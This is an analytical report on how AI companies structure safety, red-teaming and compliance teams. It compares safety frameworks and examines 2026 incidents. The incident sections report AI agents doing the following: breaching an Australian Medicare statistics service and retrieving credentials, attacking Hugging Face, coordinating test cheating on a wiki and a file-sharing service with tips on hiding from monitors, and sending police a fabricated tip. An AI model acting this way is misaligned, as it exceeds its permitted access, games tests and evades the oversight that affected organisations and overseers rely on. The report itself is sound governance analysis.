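Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than any member of OpenAI's advisory group. Under the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors to the board. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust, but does not have to approve deployments.

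The officer also makes sure the work has enough resources, and he or she checks major contracts against the policy. If staff report a breach that poses a material risk of catastrophic harm, the officer must promptly tell the board.

On paper, an Anthropic chief executive therefore needs a colleague's agreement to release a model, while OpenAI's can decide alone. The drawback of Anthropic's arrangement is that the same officer approves releases and handles complaints about them. By Schuett's test of decision power, the officer belongs in the first line and needs a separate check. The policy provided part of that check by sending complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 and has revised the policy several times since, so anyone relying on these powers should check the current text.

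### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Few companies have been as explicit as these two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, 25% means it addresses the practice partially with few details, and 75% means it describes the practice in substantial detail.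 Vague wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Anthropic ranked higher because of its governance score, which was 49% compared with OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI averaged about 33% across the other three groups, and Anthropic about 29%.

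The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. Such a company would score 75% on governance, compared with 20% for the median company, the widest gap in the study. It would score only 39% on risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks are still in development. If that is right, most companies could improve their published governance considerably without waiting for those methods.

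The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal audit. A company that wants to put safety, red-teaming and compliance under a chief risk officer, with internal audit checking the result, will therefore find few examples in its competitors' published frameworks.

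Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. OpenAI's appendix, by contrast, clearly gives the decision to the chief executive, who can bypass the advisers. The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether commitments exist and did not judge how good they are, so a framework can score well for describing an arrangement that does little to restrain anyone.

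Some frameworks also make a company's standards depend on its competitors'. The Preparedness Framework, for example, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, so it matters more who inside the company has the power to object.

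The scores have other weaknesses. They cover only frameworks, so a company with a short document scores badly even if its internal practices are strong, and a company can score well while ignoring its own promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Other ratings, which count things like published research and model cards, produce different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this study gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to read that score with some caution.

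Some of the documents have also changed since the study, which used Anthropic's policy from May 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which includes a compliance officer and a role for the Irish board, appeared only in May 2026.

As described above, Google moved responsible AI staff into Google DeepMind in 2024 and reportedly moved a responsibility team out of it in 2026. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance is among the lowest scores, and the researchers note how often its framework uses discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Because Google DeepMind has published so few firm commitments, a change of department could considerably alter how the safety work is done without breaking any of them.

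The table lists the governance scores alongside what is known about how each company arranges the work. The scores come from Stelling and colleagues and predate the 2026 changes.

| Company | Risk governance score | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases together; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision first (May 2025 policy) |
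| OpenAI | 35% | Safety reports to the vice president of research and safety; compliance has its own chief officer; advisory group recommends and chief executive decides; board can reverse the decision |
| Microsoft | 25% | Framework mentions a role close to that of a risk officer, without a detailed description |
| xAI | 16% | Framework describes no executive risk officer |
| Meta | 15% | Framework describes no executive risk officer |
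| Google DeepMind | 12% | Framework describes no executive risk officer; responsibility team reportedly due to move to global affairs |

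## The case for merging, and how separate teams fail

People who want to merge these teams argue that separate ones lose findings, interpret the same rule differently, leave some work unassigned and lack the authority to stop a launch. The best-documented cases all come from OpenAI in 2026. They can show how separate teams fail, but not whether merged teams would fail less often. In several cases, the separation probably didn't cause the failure, or a shared process would probably be enough to fix it.

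### A finding that stays with one team

If every team keeps its own records, one team can record a discovery while the people who would have to report it don't know it exists. A single record is meant to prevent this. Supporters can now cite a breach of an Australian government website as an example.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), quoted at length in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), reports that the model found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance system.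 It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reviewed the documents.

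| Date | Who knew | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as is public | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which documented the breach after a review of past training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI's security team emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, who find the email in a daily check | 84 |
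| 15 September | The same staff confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach, so a merged team would have had no finding to pass on during that time. OpenAI also did not notice the July attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

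A merged function might have saved some of the other 29 days. The security team knew by then, but it isn't public when the safety team, the compliance officer, the lawyers or Sam Altman found out. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met Altman in September and said Altman did not mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a small blog's digest of press reports. If Altman had not heard about a breach his security team had already documented, that would be good evidence of siloed governance, but if he had, the delay looks more like a decision.

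OpenAI's own explanation also suggests that it chose to wait. The company wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Waiting did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the public statement later that month listed credentials among what it had retrieved.

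Separation between teams may explain how the warning arrived better than it explains the delay, because the form of the warning looks like the work of one team acting alone. OpenAI's security staff wrote about a "security vulnerability" and used the inbox where members of the public report such things. That is normal for someone who has found a weakness in another organisation's software, but odd for telling a government that your own model has been inside its systems. A compliance officer or someone in government relations would probably have called a person.

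OpenAI's August review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the last case fell below its disclosure thresholds because the material seemed to be public. Bot Mutiny notes that the company did not explain those thresholds. The two-week gap between the first and last notices suggests that staff were deciding case by case.

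Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It isn't clear how much of that time was spent on detection, so the delay can't be compared directly with the 29 days. But slow notice evidently isn't unique to the way one company organises its teams.

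A shared process would probably have served Australia as well as a merged team would have. It would need a register that all the teams can see and a named person who must warn those affected within a set time of the first entry, even if the investigation is still open. Kwon described measures of this kind: immediate notice to those affected, regular updates, and more monitoring of models in training. Without a deadline, a merged team could have waited just as long for all the facts. Services Australia's own cybersecurity staff spent several days validating the email before the news spread much further.

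An insider can check for this problem without technical knowledge by comparing, for each of the last five incidents, the date someone first wrote it down with the date the compliance officer heard about it. Gaps of several weeks are a warning sign, and so is a compliance officer learning of an incident from a journalist.

### One promise, two readings

Safety staff write much of a safety framework, and lawyers and launch staff may have to apply it months later under a release deadline. If they interpret a sentence differently from the safety staff, the company can break a promise that everybody meant to keep. Supporters of merging say that one team would decide what the sentence means once, for both the tests and the legal record.

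In February 2026, a month after California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) set out both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

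The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated "High" for cybersecurity, which meant that the release violated the framework. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when that rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability, so the release complied under its reading.

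The second reading depends on a measurement that OpenAI can't make with confidence. The company said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that these could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) did not help the company's case, because it introduced the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't contradict the finding on autonomy, because a user can steer the model while it works. But someone who knew both the legal question and the test results might have asked for a sentence distinguishing long-running tasks from long-range autonomy.

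OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report and was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI had not yet published the separate framework it now keeps for regulators, so the argument was about the promises in the Preparedness Framework.

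It is hard to blame this on separate teams. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's safety staff and lawyers read the sentence differently, and the cross-company advisory group agreed with the conclusion on autonomy. All the visible disagreement was between OpenAI and outsiders. The timing was a clearer mistake, because OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model whose release depended on it. Even if OpenAI had intended that meaning all along, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been chosen to fit the launch. As the Midas Project pointed out, the company could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework beforehand.

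A company could catch such sentences with a rehearsal. Well before a model is ready, someone lists the promises that apply at each threshold. A safety researcher and a lawyer then independently write down what the company would have to do. If their answers differ, the company rewords the promise. The two should also agree on what happens when a test is inconclusive. For example, the company could assume the model can act autonomously until testers rule it out.

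This exercise works better with separate teams. Colleagues who drafted the sentence together know what they meant by it, so they are poor judges of how a stranger will read it. The best reply to the argument for merging is therefore that a company needs two independent readings early enough to act on them. One sign that it isn't getting them is that explanations of the framework first appear in launch documents. Another is that the head of safety and the product lawyers give different answers when asked what the next "High" rating would oblige the company to do.

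### Work that belongs to nobody

Each team can do its job properly and still leave something unchecked. Suppose the product team adds a web search tool to the chemistry model from the first section a week before launch. The safety team has tested the model without the tool, the red-teamers have attacked the filter that screens questions and answers, and the compliance officers have confirmed that the promised tests took place. All three reports are accurate, but nobody has tested the product that customers will receive. The safety team and the red-teamers may also have spent several days working on the same chemistry questions.

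A merged function with one test plan should find both the gap and the duplication, but it would still need to cover models that aren't planned for release. OpenAI's model in the Medicare case was for internal use only, so a review triggered by a proposed release would not have covered it. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" threshold. It isn't public whether anyone assessed the model's access to live government websites before the run. OpenAI has since tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring for this kind of work.

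When teams are separate, an incident can also end up with no team responsible for it. For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, to swap advice on cheating in tests OpenAI was giving them. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, some with tips on hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

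Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they behaved much like the agents in the wiki incident, using one of the company's file-sharing services as a message board to coordinate cheating on a cybersecurity test. Yet OpenAI ran a traditional security incident response for the Hugging Face attack and treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, similar to others it had already shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls the distinction real, since only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for a third party. It also points out that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into any category of incident that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to report.

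Each team's category makes sense for its own work. Security staff look for breaches, and using a wiki that anyone can edit hardly counts as one. Safety researchers look for unwanted behaviour, and may file this case with many others. Neither category gives them a reason to consider the people who run the wiki or to compare the two groups of agents. OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki, so it is unclear whether comparing the groups could have given any warning before July.

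Reuters' reporting suggests a less innocent explanation. OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, says OpenAI "kept it secret" while it dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that is narrower than the allegation, at least as Nolan reports them. If the employees are right, the finding reached the top of the company and went no further. A merged function under the same executives would have faced the same pressure, and it is easier to pressure one head than three.

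If the cause was the way the teams classified events, a common intake form would fix most of the problem. Staff would log any unexpected model behaviour in one place and record whether the model had touched a system that belongs to someone else. If it had, security and compliance staff would both review the case, however the safety team had classified it. The broad definitions in OpenAI's incident response plan, described earlier, seem wide enough on paper to have covered the wiki. Either staff did not use the plan or it didn't lead them to tell anyone outside, and reorganising the teams would not by itself fix either problem.

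For products, the equivalent is a sheet that lists the exact version, tools and settings the testers used next to those customers will get. Any difference goes back to a reviewer. Companies should be more careful about removing duplicated tests, because two teams that run the same test independently may catch each other's mistakes. Duplication is most wasteful when neither team knows about the other's work.

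Staff usually notice these gaps before anyone maps them. For example, two teams may each assume the other has tested a feature, reviewers may learn about a new tool from the launch announcement, or a test report may name the model but not the tools connected to it. Another bad sign is that staff have to decide whether a problem was "safety" or "security" before they know where to report it.

### Giving a warning the force of law

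Executives can weigh a researcher's concern about a model against the release schedule. But if a compliance officer tells them that the release would break the company's published framework, someone has to approve the breach and may later have to explain it to the Attorney General. Supporters of merging want safety findings to create the same kind of obligation. They worry that everyone will hear a sound warning from a separate safety team but no one will have to act on it.

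In the chemistry example, 3 of 200 attacks succeeded. If the framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards, the safety team has to persuade the decision-makers that 1.5% is too high. If it sets a limit of 1%, the model has failed. The company can still dispute the limit, but to release the model on time it would first have to change the rule publicly. People who know both the test results and the legal text can see this difference at once and can write such limits into the next version of the framework.

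The OpenAI cases provide some evidence that companies respond differently to legal duties, though this evidence concerns disclosure, not a launch. After the Hugging Face attack, Congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. No US law required it to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious incidents, and on 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about the wiki. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

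The comparison is suggestive because the company and the event were the same, and the main difference was how much power the people asking had. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and Reuters published its story before the confirmation, so fear of the press may have prompted the report as much as the law did.

The GPT-5.3-Codex launch is a discouraging example. A law requiring companies to keep their own promises was in force, and OpenAI released the model based on its own interpretation of what it had promised. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as very low. Such a law can give safety staff no more authority than the company has written into its plan, and the prospect of a fine gives lawyers a reason to prefer the narrower of two interpretations.

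The best reply to this argument is that companies can also give this authority directly, without merging the teams. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity after a security alert applies whether or not any law requires a pause. A company could similarly let the head of safety delay a launch for two weeks, unless the chief executive overrules the delay in writing and sends the reasons to the board. Where a legal duty exists, separate teams can still add a column to the safety report that matches each finding to the promise it affects.

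When a safety team lacks direct authority, only the items marked "legal" in launch meetings ever change the date. Researchers begin to search the framework for a clause that fits their concern, or ask a colleague in compliance to raise it for them. That can work, but only for dangers that a rule already covers. Johnston said of the Hugging Face and wiki incidents that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". A safety team that relied on the law for its influence would have had little in either case.

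## The case against merging, and how merged teams fail

Merging the teams may give safety findings the force of law, but it also brings those findings closer to people who worry mainly about lawsuits. Critics fear that lawyers will soften what safety staff write, that fewer staff will work on dangers no law mentions, that joint approval will leave nobody responsible, and that testing will turn into form-filling.

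Most of the documented cases come from Meta, because lawsuits and leaks have made many of its internal documents public. They show how the same pressures affect a large technology company, but none involves a company that merged safety, red-teaming and compliance and then failed as a result. The cases are therefore better evidence that a problem exists than that merging causes it.

### Lawyers defend the company

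The safety team documents what is wrong with the company's product, and its reports can become evidence against the company in a lawsuit. The legal function's job is to protect the company, so its lawyers may want a report changed. A lawyer in a separate department has to ask the report's author to change it. If the general counsel also runs the merged function, that request comes from the person who decides the author's pay. This argument against merging is therefore strongest when the legal function joins or leads the merger, and weaker when a company combines only safety, red-teaming and compliance.

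Legal privilege gives lawyers another reason to get involved in testing. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia listed the conditions for it in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). A client must seek legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer, and the communication must relate to that advice and be confidential. Whoever claims the privilege must prove that it applies. The privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly, which gives the lawyer a chance to talk them out of breaking the law.

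According to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, from a professional association for privacy staff, privilege is one way to protect red-team results when lawyers take part in the testing. How far it reaches depends on who ordered the work and why. For the chemistry model from the first section, where 3 of 200 attacks succeeded, US court decisions suggest roughly the following:

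- The log of 200 attempts is probably not privileged if red-teamers kept it as part of normal testing. In a dispute over an internal investigation, Spero (2022), in *Facebook, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al*, let Facebook black out requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but ordered it to hand over factual information.
- Sending the log to a lawyer afterwards probably doesn't change this. The law firm White & Case describes the Heppner ruling, in which a defendant had shared his conversations with an AI chatbot with his lawyers. The court held that this did not make them privileged after the fact.
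- A lawyer's memo on whether a 1.5% failure rate breaks the safety framework probably is privileged, because it is legal advice.
- Tests that a lawyer orders so as to advise the company are harder to classify. The Heppner court suggested that the chatbot might have counted as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the defendant to use it. A company could make a similar argument about a red team that its lawyers hired. US law also has a separate protection for material that lawyers prepare, or have others prepare, because they expect litigation.

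In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave companies more reason to want this protection. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC, which uses such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation, confirmed that it had sent them (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation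 could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

A red-teamer who writes "we can't ship this" now has to assume that an investigator may read it. The obvious defence is for lawyers to order the most sensitive tests and receive the conclusions as confidential memos, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this. Legal privilege depends on confidentiality and becomes harder to defend as more colleagues see a memo, so the people who could fix a problem may never read the memo about it.

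Meta's dispute over research on teenagers shows how lawyers can become involved in a company's research. The District of Columbia had sued Meta under the District's consumer protection law, and four of the documents Meta handed over contained messages between its researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced other lawsuits over young users' mental health. According to the ruling, two of the documents relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of the research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third dealt with lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation the researchers planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

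Meta claimed privilege and asked for the documents back. Judge Yvonne Williams refused in October 2025, because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice for this purpose, but said she was not deciding whether it had. A Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

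Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the federal court's reasoning. In two of the documents, staff discussed rewording a study proposal but did not change it. The third showed, at most, a discussion with lawyers about redesigning the study. In the last, lawyers suggested changes to the slides, and the slides were changed. Meta confirmed that it still had the earlier versions, so the court found that nobody had destroyed evidence. It ordered Meta to hand over those versions and warned that its ruling would have no basis if they did not exist.

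Williams's order still stands in the District of Columbia, where the appeals court declined to overturn it in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court applied a demanding test, under which Meta would have won only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion.

The courts disagree about the law, but they agree that Meta's lawyers commented on the substance of research while lawsuits were under way. The federal court in California found it enough that the old versions survived. But the executives who were meant to see the presentation would have had no reason to ask for the earlier version of an edited slide, so lawyers can weaken a safety finding without breaking the law.

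A company that routes its red-teaming through lawyers may get less frank reports and still have to hand them over, because legal privilege may not cover them. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, says that in-house lawyers pushed him to change his findings. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in August that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not cover. She also doubted that his testimony was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media. California's state courts apply a different test, so the same comment might be privileged in one court but not in another.

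Lawyers still have good reasons to read safety reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta on the privilege question, explains that lawyers look for wording an opponent could distort. A researcher's guess may read like the company's conclusion, or someone may write "this is negligence" without intending a legal judgement. In the chemistry example, a red-teamer might write that the model "gives anyone a recipe for poison gas". A lawyer who asks for the exact result, one working procedure in 200 attempts, makes the report more accurate.

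A company can keep this benefit by having the red-teamer enter each finding in a register before any lawyer reads it. Only the red-teamer can change the finding, and the register keeps every version. Lawyers write their advice in a separate, restricted file. An insider assessing the company can ask for the first and last versions of a recent safety report and find out who requested each change. This precaution is sensible even if nobody at Meta acted improperly. There is no sign that Meta's researchers belonged to the same department as the lawyers, so separate departments alone would not have prevented the dispute.

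### Dangers that no law mentions

Suppose one tester has a free week before the chemistry model's launch. She could finish the summary of test results that SB 53 requires, or look into complaints that the model encourages lonely users to stop seeing their friends. A missing summary could bring a fine, while the complaints fall well short of California's definition of catastrophic risk. A manager who answers for both jobs will give her the summary, and will probably do the same before the next launch, so the team stops investigating such complaints without anyone having decided to stop.

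A company can keep such a subject in a voluntary framework alongside the legal one, but that doesn't provide the staff to work on it.

Meta's plans for Europe fit this pattern. In May 2025 the company was preparing to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). For products and user data in the European Union, however, decisions and oversight were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The EU has stricter rules for online platforms, and Allyn and Bond concluded that its users might be somewhat insulated from the change. If so, how much human attention a product received would depend on where the law required it. The documents do not establish that legal requirements were Meta's reason for treating the EU differently.

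The history of Meta's reviews is also a counterargument to the critics. The company has been under an agreement with the FTC on personal data since 2012, and current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that product privacy reviews became mandatory as a result. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later called those reviews "the backbone of how we make decisions and build", according to IAPP. Meta was extending the same system to youth protection, AI governance and security, and he hoped for a "one-stop shop". Subjects with weaker legal backing could thus use a system that Meta had built because of a legal duty, whereas a separate youth safety team would have had to find the money for its own.

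Legal backing does not always protect jobs either. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 positions in privacy and risk management, seemingly from the teams that handled its 2019 settlement with the FTC, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Under that settlement Meta paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039. OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams without merging them with compliance. Specialists can lose their jobs under any arrangement. The critics are right that legal deadlines draw attention away from other work, but they have little evidence that merging teams leads to more job losses.

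A merged function can resist the pull toward legally required testing by reserving some of its testers' time, perhaps a fifth, for subjects the safety team picks without reference to any law. The head of the function should have to give a written reason for taking that time away. A company can check whether the reserve exists in practice by counting the last quarter's findings that have no legal clause attached. If there are none, the testers have probably stopped looking for problems the law doesn't cover.

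### Everyone approved it

When several departments have to approve something together, each can become less careful because the others are also approving it. The lawyers assume the safety staff considered the harm, and the safety staff assume the lawyers would have raised anything serious. An engineer who feels uneasy signs anyway because three other people already have.

Four reviewers who rely on each other can catch less than one careful reviewer. Suppose four reviewers work independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a bad rule in a long document. All four will miss it about 6% of the time. If each relies on the others and reads so quickly that the chance falls to 10%, all four will miss it about 66% of the time. A single careful reviewer would miss it 50% of the time.

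Meta's rules for its chatbots are a well-known example of a bad policy that several departments approved. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what behaviour to accept when building and training the company's AI products. According to a Reuters review, published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the document.

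Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. If the passages did contradict existing policy, several departments approved them without noticing, as critics of joint approval would expect.

The law was little help to the reviewers on some of the other passages. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out that producing troubling content is different from letting a user post it, and that the legal consequences of this difference were still unsettled. A lawyer checking for clear violations could in good faith have found none, and colleagues might then wrongly conclude that the passages were acceptable.

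Court papers from January 2026 complicate this account by showing that Meta staff did object to related plans. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that romantic chatbots portraying minors for adult users were not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block them, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. In another exchange, reported in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, an employee recalled having "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and said the AI group's leaders had pushed back. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to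 chatbot companions despite warnings from safety staff. Stone accused New Mexico's attorney general, who brought the case, of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture".

These messages are about the products, so they don't establish whether anyone objected to the passages Reuters found. But some safety staff did speak clearly and were overruled, which suggests that silence was not Meta's only problem. A list of departments that approved a document can hide both problems, because it doesn't record whether anyone approved under protest or was overruled by a superior.

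Joint approval also has a real advantage, because four people are harder to pressure than one. A company can keep this advantage and avoid most of the risk by having each person sign a different statement. For example, the lawyer signs that the rules break no law the company is subject to, and the head of child safety signs that they are acceptable for a 13-year-old, so neither can shift responsibility to the other. Anyone judging such a process can ask when a signatory last refused to approve a release or added a condition. If nobody can remember a case, the signatures probably mean very little.

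### When review becomes routine

Compliance officers want to run the same test in the same format every time, so they can show a regulator that the company did what it promised. Red-teamers need to keep changing their tests, because an attack that worked last year may be useless now and the most valuable attack is one nobody has thought of. If a merged function judges both groups by the same measures, such as the number of reviews completed on time, red-teamers will learn to repeat old attacks rather than look for new ones.

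In the chemistry example, the company might put the 200 attacks on a permanent list. The developers would train the next model to resist them, and the next report would record no successful attacks. The company could prove it had run every promised test, but it would know less about the model than it did after the first round.

Meta arrived at something similar, for understandable reasons, when it changed its risk reviews in 2025. Allyn and Bond report that under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks for itself that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. In terms of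 the three lines model, the first line answers the second line's written questions, usually without the second line reviewing the answers.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

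Meta disputes much of this. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues" and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Sherman told the IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said the system applied rules that people had written in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and passed anything the rules didn't cover to a human. On this account, the change freed experts from routine work so they could spend their time on hard cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, also thought automation could reduce duplicated effort, as long as people kept checking it.

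Even a well-designed questionnaire can only cover risks that somebody has already thought of. If Meta reviewed 1,000 product changes and automated 90% of the decisions, people would look closely at 100. If 1% of the other 900 contained a danger the questions did not cover, nine such changes would go out, and an audit of whether teams had answered correctly would not catch them.

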